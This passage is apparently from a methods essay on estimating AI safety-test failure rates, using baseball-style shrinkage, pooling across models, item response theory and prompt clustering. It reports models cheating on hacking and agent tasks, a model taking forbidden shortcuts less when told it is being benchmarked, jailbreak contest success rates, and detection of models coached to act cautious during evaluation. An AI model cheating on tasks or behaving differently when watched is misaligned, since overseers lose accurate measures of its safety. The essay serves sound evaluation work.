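Players' records differed greatly in length, so Brown first transformed each average:

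$$X = \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{\text{hits}+1/4}{\text{at-bats}+1/2}}$$

On this scale the luck variance is close to 1/(4n) for good and bad hitters alike, which makes their records easier to compare. Brown then added up the squared prediction errors and subtracted the part due to luck in the second half, which no method could have predicted. The table gives each method's remaining error as a fraction of the error from using raw first-half averages. Figures are comparable only within a column, because each column has its own scale.

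| Prediction for the second half | All batters | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own first-half average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group's first-half average | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| James-Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| Shrinkage, talent spread from simple variances | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| Shrinkage, talent spread by maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| Shrinkage with no assumed shape for talent | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |

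Players' own first-half averages predicted their second-half results less accurately than giving every player the same average. The best shrinkage method had an error about 40% below that of the single average and about half that of the players' raw averages. But shrinkage by maximum likelihood did worse than the single average.

Pitchers caused most of the trouble. Teams choose them for their pitching, and in the first half they batted .153 on average, compared with .255 for everyone else, so the true talents in the combined group form two clusters instead of one bell curve. Pitchers also bat much less often, averaging 25 at-bats in the first half against 158 for the others. The maximum-likelihood method gives more weight to players with longer records when it estimates the spread in talent. Those players were mostly good hitters with similar averages, so the method estimated very little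 spread and shrank nearly everyone to almost the same value. The method that used simple variances counted every player equally, estimated a wider spread and shrank the averages less.

The most successful method makes no assumption about the shape of the talent distribution. It counts how many players have averages near a given value and moves each estimate towards where the players cluster. A batter at .150 stays near the other weak hitters instead of moving towards .240. In effect, the method separated pitchers from other batters, though imperfectly, without using data on who pitched.

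Separating pitchers from other players is simpler and works at least as well. Once Brown did this, predicting that every player would match his group's average did about as well as any shrinkage method. The grouping already captured the largest real difference between players, so the more elaborate methods had less to add. The method that did best on the combined data was the worst of the shrinkage methods for pitchers, probably because 81 players were too few to show where they cluster.

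The shrinkage methods might rank differently in another season. Brown simulated the non-pitchers' results and found that the differences between methods varied by 0.05 to 0.20 on the scale used in the table, which is more than most of the gaps in that column. The simulations clearly showed, however, that the raw averages were worse than every other method.

The raw average becomes a better predictor as the record gets longer, as n/(n+K) implies. With one month of data, Brown found no better predictor than the averages of the two groups. With five months, a non-pitcher's own average predicted the last month almost as well as the group average did, and some shrinkage methods were noticeably better than either. Brown also checked whether the binomial model described luck accurately, and found that monthly totals fitted a constant true average for each batter reasonably well, though some batters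 looked streaky over ten-day spells.

For the non-pitchers, Brown's simulations used a talent variance of 0.0011 on the transformed scale, which fits the real data. The luck variance is 1/(4n), so K is 1/(4 × 0.0011), or about 227 at-bats. Carleton's data give 780 for the same statistic, after undoing the halving. The two studies used different methods and seasons, but much of the gap probably comes from their choice of players. Brown included anyone with at least 11 at-bats, from stars to substitutes who barely belonged in the league, while Carleton's batters were all established professionals. Talent varies more in Brown's group, so it takes fewer at-bats to separate from luck.

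### Why some statistics take years

Carty's companion study of pitchers for Baseball Prospectus has the most extreme contrast. A pitcher's strikeout rate deserves equal weight with the league average after 126 batters, but the share of balls in play that become hits takes 3,729 balls in play, or about eight seasons. Luck per trial is only slightly larger for balls in play, so the difference comes mainly from how little pitchers' true rates vary. If pitchers strike out about 18% of batters and allow hits on about 30% of balls in play, these values of K imply that true rates have a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points for strikeouts and only 0.75 points for hits on balls in play.

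The same event can need different numbers of trials for batters and pitchers. When a pitch hits a batter, it counts once for the batter and once for the pitcher, so the average rate and the luck in each turn are the same for both. Yet Carty's value of K for this event is 501 turns for batters and 1,346 for pitchers. Batters' rates vary more than pitchers' do, perhaps because some batters stand closer to the plate, so it takes fewer turns to separate their talent from luck.

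## Using other models' records to estimate one model's rate

AI testers can fill out a new model's record with results from other models, much as baseball analysts fill out a player's short record with league-average turns at bat.

### From a group of models to an estimate

The tester first chooses a comparison group of models that went through the same test with the same judge. Suppose their true failure rates have mean m and standard deviation s. A beta-binomial model assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution and that luck then determines how many trials each model fails. The beta distribution with the right mean and spread is Beta(mK, (1−m)K), where

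$$K = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2} - 1$$

This is the same regression constant as in baseball. The −1 appears because the variance due to luck in one trial, averaged over the group, is m(1−m) − s².

If the new model then fails k of n trials, its distribution becomes Beta(mK + k, (1−m)K + n − k), and the average of that distribution is the estimate:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{mK + k}{K + n}$$

The tester can also compute an upper quantile of the same distribution, using a function found in most spreadsheets. If the group model is right, the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the 95% quantile.

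Suppose the group's average failure rate is 5% and the new model has no failures in 50 trials. If the group's true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, K is 0.0475/0.0009 − 1, or about 52. Adding 52 imaginary trials with 2.6 failures to the model's 50 real ones gives an estimate of 2.6/102, or 2.5%. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, K is about 474 and the estimate is 4.5%.

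| Group mean | Spread of true rates | K | Estimate after 0 failures in 50 | 95% upper quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 52 | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 1 point | 474 | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 998 | 0.095% | 0.29% |

The exact upper bound for 0 failures in 50 trials is 5.8%, whatever the group. The quantile in the second row is higher because the other models' records gave the tester good reason to expect a rate near 5%, and 50 trials without a failure are weak evidence against it.

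In the last row, the quantile is one-twentieth of the exact bound, but the new model's trials account for almost none of the difference. The quantile was already 0.30% before the first trial, and it would take about 1,000 clean trials to halve the estimate.

Using other models' records doesn't always reduce the number of trials needed. To get the 95% quantile below 5%, a model in the first group needs about 61 clean trials and one in the second group needs about 167, compared with 59 for the exact bound. If the group's mean and spread were both 2%, about ten clean trials would be enough, because most of the evidence would come from the other models.

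### Taking luck out of the spread

The spread s describes the models' true rates, not their observed rates. If 20 models all had a true rate of 5% and got 50 trials each, their observed rates would still have a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. A tester who used that figure as s would get a K just under 50, even though a new model's own record should get no weight because the true rates are all the same.

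If each model has n trials and V is the variance of the observed rates, the variance of the true rates is approximately

$$s^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{m(1-m)}{n}\right)$$

Suppose the group averages 5%, each model had 50 trials, and the observed standard deviation is 4.3 points. Luck accounts for about half of that variance. Subtracting it leaves a true spread of 3 points and a K of 52, which gives an estimate of 2.5% for a model with no failures in its 50 trials. Without the subtraction, K would be 25 and the estimate would be 1.7%, which gives too much weight to a short clean record.

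When the models have different numbers of trials, testers can use maximum likelihood, which picks the m and K that make the full set of observed counts most probable. This can go wrong, as it did with Brown's pitchers, when the length of a record is related to the rate. The two could easily be related for AI models, since testers may give more trials to the models that worry them.

Even a correct formula gives a poor estimate when the group of models is small. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models hacking exercises and counted the runs in which they tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for a solution. All five did, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the counts. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 and GPT-5.5 in 54. The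 rates for Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%) correspond to 43 and 37 runs out of 475.

The five rates average 11.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and K is about 210. But if observed rates are roughly normal and the runs independent, a 95% interval for the true rates' standard deviation is 0.6 to 7.3 points, which corresponds to K from about 3,000 down to about 18. If a sixth model cheated in 2 of 50 runs, its estimated rate would be 10.9% with K at 3,000 and 5.8% with K at 18.

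Shorter tests make this worse. If five models have 50 trials each and true rates that average 5% with a spread of 3 points, there is roughly a 30% chance that their observed rates will vary no more than luck would explain. The formula then gives a spread of zero, K becomes infinite, and the new model gets the group average regardless of its own record. With 20 models, the chance of this is roughly 5%. A spread of zero from a handful of models is therefore unreliable, and it is better to report the estimate for several plausible values of K or to use a fully Bayesian model that treats the spread as uncertain too.

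### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, is a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026 it covered 20 models, whose cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

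Each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Some scenarios probably had several variants, because one variant per scenario would make 125 runs and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%, but GPT-6.2 Sol's rate is 1.1%. The error bars are a better guide than the number of runs to how much information a model's record provides. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce.

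Gray Swan and Faisal together give rates for 12 of the 20 models, including the lowest and highest. These 12 rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Luck accounts for a negligible part of that spread, and K is about 3. The other eight models fall between the lowest and highest, so K for the full set is probably a little higher, but still very small.

Because K is so small, the group provides very little information about a new model. A new model that didn't cheat in 50 runs would get an estimate of 1.1%. If Astra's record is also worth about 140 runs, its estimate would rise by about half, from 0.8% to 1.2%. This is because the group adds the equivalent of three average runs, which include more than half a case of cheating, while Astra's own record amounts to only about one case.

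A narrower group gives a much larger K. Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 (also 4.1%) cheated in an average of 2.5% of runs. If each model had 140 runs, the spread in their true rates is about 1.3 points and K is about 155, though four models with the same true rate could also produce results this close together. Adding one more Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of runs, lowers K to 17.

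Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break the models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of them worked. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the true rates average 2.8% and their standard deviation is about a quarter of that range, K is about 34. Each model in the contest faced about 200,000 attempts on average, so its rate can be estimated without the other models' records. But a new model that withstood 50 attempts by similar attackers would have an estimated rate of 1.1%, well below its exact bound of 5.8%.

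### Software for pooling results

Some AI researchers already pool results in this way. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's software for it and recommends the method particularly for tests with fewer than 20 data points. Such tests are increasingly common because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

HiBayES replaces the beta distribution with a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)). This makes it easier to add layers, such as questions within topics or models within developers. The software estimates the spread at each layer jointly with the other parameters, so the final interval includes uncertainty about how much to pool.

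In one example, Luettgau and colleagues pool results across subjects for a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates, 47% and 84% correct, are close to the raw scores, as expected with so many questions. The overall score changes more. HiBayES puts it midway between the two subjects' scores, whereas counting every question equally would give about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning questions.

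Testers shouldn't copy this example's priors when failures are rare. The priors put the overall average between roughly 10% and 90% with 95% probability, which suits a test of coding ability but not a failure rate of 1%. They also set the expected spread between subjects at around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Near a failure rate of 5%, that is about half a percentage point, so K would be about 2,100 and 50 clean trials would lower the estimate only to 4.9%. Outweighing such a prior can take thousands of trials.

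Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies inside the wider one. This is risky for short safety tests. With a uniform prior, one failure in 20 trials gives an interval from about 0.3% to 21%. Twenty failures in 1,000 trials give an interval from about 1% to 3%, which lies inside the first. Under this rule, the two models would count as equivalent, even though the first could easily fail five times as often. A non-inferiority test with a margin set in advance avoids this mistake.

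The gain from pooling can also be small. *HSPR* (2026) describes a method for estimating software agents' benchmark scores from partial results, in which success rates vary between groups according to a beta distribution. Removing the beta distribution raised the average error from 1.66 to 1.81 percentage points across 133 agent configurations, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

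### Item response theory

Exam designers pool information about questions as well as about test-takers, using item response theory. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions and up to 192 models. Their formula for the probability that model m gives the safe answer to question j is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

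Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates models with ability above b from those below. Each ability has a standard normal prior, so the estimate for a model with few answers stays close to the group average.

The strength of that pull depends on which questions the model answered. Each question adds a²P(1−P) to a total called the information, I, and the model's own answers get a weight of roughly I/(I+1). If a is 1 and the model has a 50% chance of passing, each question adds 0.25, so four such questions get as much weight as the group. If the model has a 99% chance of passing, each question adds only about 0.01, so it takes about 100 questions to match the group's weight.

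When models often fail, a few well-chosen questions can give a useful estimate of a model's score. On three of eight benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. But by 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

The savings don't carry over to rare failures, because questions that nearly every model passes provide little information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 questions that either lacked usable answers or had the same result for every model. Questions with the same result for every model can't separate the models in the group, but a new model could be the first to fail one, and that failure might be the most important result in the test for a release decision.

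The questions' ratings needed shrinkage too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions. On AdvBench, these questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the second half. Adding priors that pull extreme values inwards raised this to 68%.

The study also helps testers decide when results on one benchmark can inform estimates on another. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89, so a model's record on one is a good guide to the other. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlation with either is around −0.7. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses. A single safety score explained only 47% of the variation in abilities, compared with 77%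 for three separate factors, so pulling every result towards one overall "safety" average would often move it in the wrong direction.

### A new model may not resemble the old ones

Shrinkage assumes that, before the test, the tester had no reason to expect the new model to be better or worse than others in the group. That is a strong assumption about AI, because developers change each model on purpose. In Gray Swan's cheating test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The newer models cheated less in both families, but the next model could cheat more.

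A new model can also respond differently to the test than earlier models did. In tentative experiments reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who relied on the predecessor's record wouldn't have expected the line to matter.

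Validation on existing models can miss this problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their short benchmarks on models drawn at random from the same pool as the models used to build the benchmarks. They caution that the questions may not stay informative for future models. Fitting the group on older models and predicting newer ones would be a harder and more relevant check.

The danger is greatest when a model's predecessors were very safe. Suppose their failure rates averaged 0.1% with a spread of 0.1 points, so that K is about 1,000, and the new model fails 3 of 50 trials. Its estimated failure rate is 0.38%, with a 95% quantile of 0.74%. Even that quantile is below the Clopper-Pearson interval from the model's own record, which runs from 1.3% to 16.5%, because the predecessors' records far outweigh the 50 new trials.

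The tester can catch this case by checking how likely so many failures would be if the new model belonged to that group. The chance of three or more failures in 50 trials would be about 1 in 10,000, so the tester should stop using the group to estimate the new model's rate.

Heavy-tailed priors can make the correction automatic, because they give some probability to rates far from the group's. For example, a prior could give the new model a 95% chance of belonging to the group and a 5% chance of being different, with any true failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely if it is different. After three failures in 50 trials, the probability that the model is different rises to 91%, and its estimated failure rate rises to 7.1%. If the initial chance of being different is 1% instead of 5%, the estimate is still 5.3%.

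This protection is weaker when the record is clean. After 50 trials without a failure, the chance that the model differs from the earlier ones falls from 5% to 0.1%, but mainly because the prior allows different models to have very high failure rates, which 50 trials easily rule out. If their rates are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, the chance falls only to about 1%. The tester has to decide in advance how often a dangerous new model might fail, and can't determine that from the earlier models' records.

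The pattern of answers can help too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic that flags models for failing easy questions while passing hard ones. They told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on certain questions. With a threshold that flags 10% of normal models, the statistic caught 90% to 97% of the models told to be cautious on certain questions, but only 35% of those told to be cautious throughout. A model that becomes more cautious throughout looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. When they also compared each model with its own earlier ability estimate, they detected 94% or more in both situations.

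### Deciding on an upper quantile

Efron and Morris judged shrinkage by its total squared error, which counts overestimates and underestimates equally. That makes sense for batting averages, but when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, underestimating its failure rate can be much worse than overestimating it. The average error across many models can be low even if one dangerous model's failure rate is underestimated and the model is released.

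The tester can account for this by using the distribution that produces the estimate. If each percentage point of underestimation is c times as bad as a point of overestimation, the tester should report the figure that the true rate has a 1/(c+1) chance of exceeding. This is the 75% quantile if underestimates are three times as bad, and the 95% quantile if they are 19 times as bad. For 0 failures in 50 trials and the group with a mean of 5% and a spread of 3 points, these quantiles are 3.4% and 5.5%, compared with an average of 2.5%. A developer who can accept a rate of at most 5% would release the model based on the average, but not the 95% quantile.

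The average is still the right figure when harm is proportional to the number of failures, as it might be for mildly offensive answers, because it gives the expected harm. An upper quantile is better when the decision depends on whether the rate exceeds a limit.

Using a quantile doesn't help if the group is wrong. The new model with three failures had a 95% quantile of 0.74%, far below anything its own trials supported. The distribution also has to include uncertainty about K, or the quantile will reflect too little uncertainty.

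### Who chooses the group

A developer who chooses the comparison group after seeing the results can pick one that makes its model look safer. The table uses the three groups from Gray Swan's cheating test to estimate the cheating rate of a new model that cheated in either 0 or 5 of 50 runs.

| Comparison group | K | Estimate for 0 in 50 | Estimate for 5 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models with reported rates | 3 | 1.1% | 10.6% |
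| Astra, Sol, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 | 17 | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| The same without Opus 5 | 155 | 1.9% | 4.3% |

If the model has five cases of cheating, leaving Opus 5 out of the group cuts the estimate in half. If the model has a clean record, the developer would prefer the widest group, even though its average is much worse, because its small K gives the model's own record more weight. No single group always gives the most favorable estimate, so a rule such as "use a cautious group" isn't enough.

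Luettgau and colleagues answer the complaint that priors are subjective by noting that readers can criticise a prior once it is stated. They consider past results from the same developer or model family a reasonable basis for one. But readers can criticise the choice of group only if they know which models the developer left out. The developer should therefore set a rule for inclusion before the test, such as "every model from the past year that took this version of the test", and include every model that qualifies. The group should exclude the new model, because its results would otherwise count twice.

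Subgroups are reasonable when they are based on something other than the results, such as the developer, the size of the model or the training method. But they leave fewer models for estimating the spread within each subgroup. One compromise is a hierarchical model, which pulls each model's estimate towards its family's and each family's towards the whole group's, but with only two or three models per family the answer will depend heavily on the priors.

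The developer should also report the raw counts and the exact bound, as with any informative prior. For the first case in this section, a full statement would be "0 failures in 50 trials, exact 95% upper bound 5.8%; estimated rate 2.5%, 95% upper quantile 5.5%, using a group with a mean of 5% and a spread of 3 points". If the developer also lists the models in the group and their counts, a reader who would have chosen a different group can redo the calculation.

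## What counts as one trial

"No failures in 50 trials" could mean that testers tried 50 prompts once each, or five prompts ten times each. With 50 unrelated prompts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%. With five prompts, the tester can safely claim only a 45% bound, because a model that passes a prompt once may well pass it the other nine times too. The calculations so far apply to independent trials, so the tester has to decide which results are independent before using these calculations.

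### Units and the claims they support

| Unit | What counts as a failure | Claim that a low failure rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One harmful response | A user who sends a prompt like these once will rarely get a harmful response |
| Attempt | One successful try at a harmful request, often with new wording | A single try at a request like these will rarely work |
| Prompt | Enough harmful responses to the same prompt, under a stated rule | Few prompts like these break the model, under that rule |
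| Scenario | A harmful response to any tested wording of the same request | Few requests like these succeed in any of those wordings |
| Campaign | Success at any point by one tester with a set amount of time | Testers with similar skill and time will rarely succeed |

The rule for scoring a prompt can greatly change a model's results. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, runs each prompt ten times and counts it as refused if the model refuses at least seven times. A model that answered every prompt three times out of ten would have a perfect score, although 30% of its responses were failures. If one harmful response were enough to fail a prompt, the same model would fail every prompt.

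Many prompts can come from a few scenarios. *BioDisclose* (2026) tests whether models give out restricted biomedical information. For each way of framing the request, it uses 120 prompts, made by wording 24 scenarios five ways each. If a model passed all 120, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.5% if the prompts counted as 120 independent trials, but 11.7% if they counted as 24. Every framing uses the same 24 scenarios, so adding framings doesn't add scenarios.

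Conversations add two more units, the turn and the session. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and categories of harm. If each conversation had five turns, the other 11.1% of turns could all fall in 11% of conversations or be spread over as many as 56%. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 for misleading behaviour by running about 4,100 simulated sessions and having another AI model review them. A rate per session is closer to what a user experiences over a conversation, but sessions that share a scenario still aren't independent.

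### Four of 328 prompts

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 gives a count of prompts, though the unit is easy to mistake. Kaur reports that on four of the 328 prompts, the model gave a response that the testers judged more harmful than a fixed example refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%.

But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. If the testers used another rule, such as an average score, that range is unreliable. According to the card, the model failed in about half of its responses to one of the four flagged prompts, so the failures on that prompt weren't isolated accidents.

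Kaur points out that a claim about deployment needs the missing per-response rate, because users receive responses. Anthropic could have supplied it by publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt. For any test with several responses per prompt, those counts let readers calculate the rate per prompt or per response and estimate how strongly the results cluster by prompt.

### A campaign that adapts is one trial

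An expert red-teamer who sends a model 100 prompts adapts after each response, dropping what failed and developing what seemed promising. Kaur argues that such a tester has run one trial, however many prompts it took. The prompts depend on each other, and they all depend on the expert's skill and first ideas. If the expert starts with a poor theory of the model's weaknesses, most of the 100 prompts may be wasted.

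Counting those prompts as independent trials would give an upper bound of 2.95% after a clean campaign. If the whole campaign counts as one trial, the exact bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Ten clean campaigns would lower the bound to 26%, supporting the claim that fewer than 26% of similar campaigns would succeed. Each of the ten would have to start afresh, with a different tester or random seed and no shared notes.

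The betting method for sequential tests allows each prompt to depend on earlier results, but only if no prompt is too easy to pass. Nobody can guarantee that when an expert makes up prompts during the test.

One campaign can still be strong evidence if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a clean campaign is nine times as probable for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five clean repetitions have a likelihood ratio of only 7.6, because the success rates for the two kinds of model are so close.

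To learn the first of these rates, the developer has to run the campaign on models known to be unsafe. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report the campaign's success rate against them. Measuring the rate also takes many campaigns, because nine successes in ten campaigns would give a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 99.7%.

### The design effect

Repeated responses to one prompt carry some new information, but less than responses to new prompts. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike responses to the same prompt are. If a fraction p of all responses are failures, a prompt that has just produced a failure has a p + ρ(1−p) chance of producing another. When p is 5%, that chance is 5% if ρ is 0, 52.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 100% if ρ is 1.

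This gives a simple way to estimate ρ. If 4% of all responses fail, but 40% fail when another response to the same prompt has failed, then ρ is (0.40 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 0.38.

To see what clustering does to the error, consider the number of failures in m responses to one prompt. If the responses were independent, its variance would be mp(1−p). Each of the m(m−1) ordered pairs of responses adds a covariance of ρp(1−p), so the variance becomes

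$$mp(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a tester samples 15 prompts 20 times each and the correlation between outcomes on the same prompt (ρ) is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 300 responses are equivalent to 300/10.5, or about 29, independent trials. For a model with a 5% failure rate, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 300 independent trials.

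| How the tester gets 300 responses | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, once each | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 prompts, 3 times each | 250 | 150 | 107 |
| 60 prompts, 5 times each | 214 | 100 | 65 |
| 30 prompts, 10 times each | 158 | 55 | 33 |
| 15 prompts, 20 times each | 103 | 29 | 17 |

Collecting more responses to the same prompts soon stops helping. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, a limit of 30 in the worked example. Twenty responses per prompt give an effective sample size of 29, so another thousand per prompt would add the equivalent of about one independent trial.

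Results from different prompts can also cluster. In *BioTIER*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly answered 20 prompts, nine of them from a single theme of only 12 prompts. Without that theme, the model would have had 11 failures instead of 20. The same formula applies, with m as the number of prompts per theme or template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts from each template and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

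### Why the effective sample size is only a rough guide

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the formula for the exact upper bound, because the exact interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials. For 15 prompts with 20 clean responses each, the effective sample size is 28.6, which would give a bound of 10.0%. A more serious problem is that the design effect describes the variance of the observed rate, and that variance doesn't determine the chance of a clean record.

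For example, ρ is 0.5 if prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution whose two parameters add up to 1. It is also 0.5 if a few prompts fail about 55% of the time and the rest never fail. In the second case, 20 responses are almost certain to expose a dangerous prompt, and the upper bound is 10.0%. In the first case, the bound is 5.5% with the same ρ and number of responses.

| Calculation for 0 failures in 15 × 20 responses | 95% upper bound |
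|---|---|
| 300 independent trials | 1.0% |
| Beta-distributed prompt rates, ρ = 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Effective sample size in the exact formula | 10.0% |
| 15 independent trials, one per prompt | 18.1% |

The last bound holds for any ρ, provided the prompts are drawn independently from the population of interest. A prompt can't pass 20 times in a row more often than it passes once, so a model with an average failure rate of p has at most a (1−p)^15 chance of a clean record. This is the safest bound when the tester knows nothing about ρ. A clean record can't be used to estimate ρ, because it has no failures to compare between prompts. Any tighter bound therefore depends on evidence about ρ from elsewhere, such as other models' results on the same prompts.

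Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the full number of responses beside a bound that models the clustering. In this example the first bound would be 1.0%, which readers could easily take as the result. A report that includes it should label it as assuming independence.

### Ten templates or a hundred

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of clustering directly. A small language model answered maths problems that were variants of the same templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems to see how much the score varied between sets.

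| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | How often the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about equally wide in all four cases, so a reader could not have told from it that the last set contained much less information. If ρ is 0.74, as Qiu estimates, the design-effect formula implies that 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

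Testers could have predicted most of this. Qiu estimated ρ and related quantities from the templates based on 15 original questions, then predicted how much the standard deviation would grow for templates based on the other 85. Across 20 ways of dividing the questions, the median predicted factor was 3.49 and the median measured factor was 3.52. The error for a single division ranged from −13% to +16%.

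The design-effect formula alone predicts a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8. This is too low here because Qiu had a limited stock of templates. A set of 100 uses a large share of that stock, so such sets resemble each other more than sets from an endless supply would. Qiu's fuller prediction accounts for this. But a safety claim is usually about prompts beyond the tester's stock, and for such claims Qiu recommends widening the ordinary interval by a factor of 2.8. With ten templates, this raised the interval's coverage to 93%. A common alternative, resampling whole templates from the test, reached only 85% because ten templates contain too little information about how templates differ.

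Results from earlier models can replace a pilot. On a benchmark of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu used results from ten earlier AI systems to predict the effect of concentrating 40 tasks in a few repositories. With two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median effect for 119 other systems, and using three earlier systems was nearly as accurate as using ten. Clustering was much weaker on this benchmark, with ρ around 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

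The value of ρ depends on the model as well as the test. Across the coding systems, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. Qiu studied only maths and coding, where failures are common. In a safety test with only a few failures, any estimate of ρ would be much less precise, so testers should try several plausible values.

Some apparent clustering comes from the mix of topics and is easy to remove. In another maths test, Qiu drew each set of problems from 12 of 35 groups defined by subject and difficulty, and scores varied almost three times as much as expected. When every set had the same mix of groups, the excess variation disappeared. A red-team tester can get the same benefit by fixing in advance how many prompts come from each category of harm.

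### More prompts or more responses per prompt

If new prompts cost nothing, the best way to estimate an average failure rate is to use each prompt once. But a good prompt may take an expert an hour to write and check, while another response costs a few cents. Suppose a new prompt costs c times as much as generating and judging one response. The most precise estimate for a given budget comes from sampling each prompt about

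$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

times. With c = 20 and ρ = 0.5, that is 4.5. On a budget of $1,000, with prompts at $20 and responses at $1, a tester could run:

- 47 prompts once each, worth 47 independent trials
- 40 prompts five times each, worth 67
- 25 prompts 20 times each, worth 48.

If ρ were 0.1, about 13 responses per prompt would be best. At Qiu's value of 0.74, the best number would be between two and three. The choice doesn't have to be exact, since four or six responses would do nearly as well as five in this example.

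A tester who wants to find individual prompts where a model is weak needs more responses to each. If a model fails a prompt 10% of the time, ten responses have a 65% chance of including at least one failure. Broadwater (2026) argues for this kind of repeated testing in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. On about 90 safety prompts, models with similar scores at three responses per prompt could have substantially different failure rates when sampled more times.

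Part of that difference may come from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are. The shallow test used a temperature of zero, while the deeper one also used 0.5 and 0.8. All of Broadwater's responses also came from only about 90 prompts. Collecting more responses per prompt makes the estimated failure rate on those prompts more precise, but ρ soon limits how much it improves an estimate for other prompts.

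### How far to trust a single response

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how often a single response to a prompt is typical of the model. Four small open models each received 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced responses with different labels.

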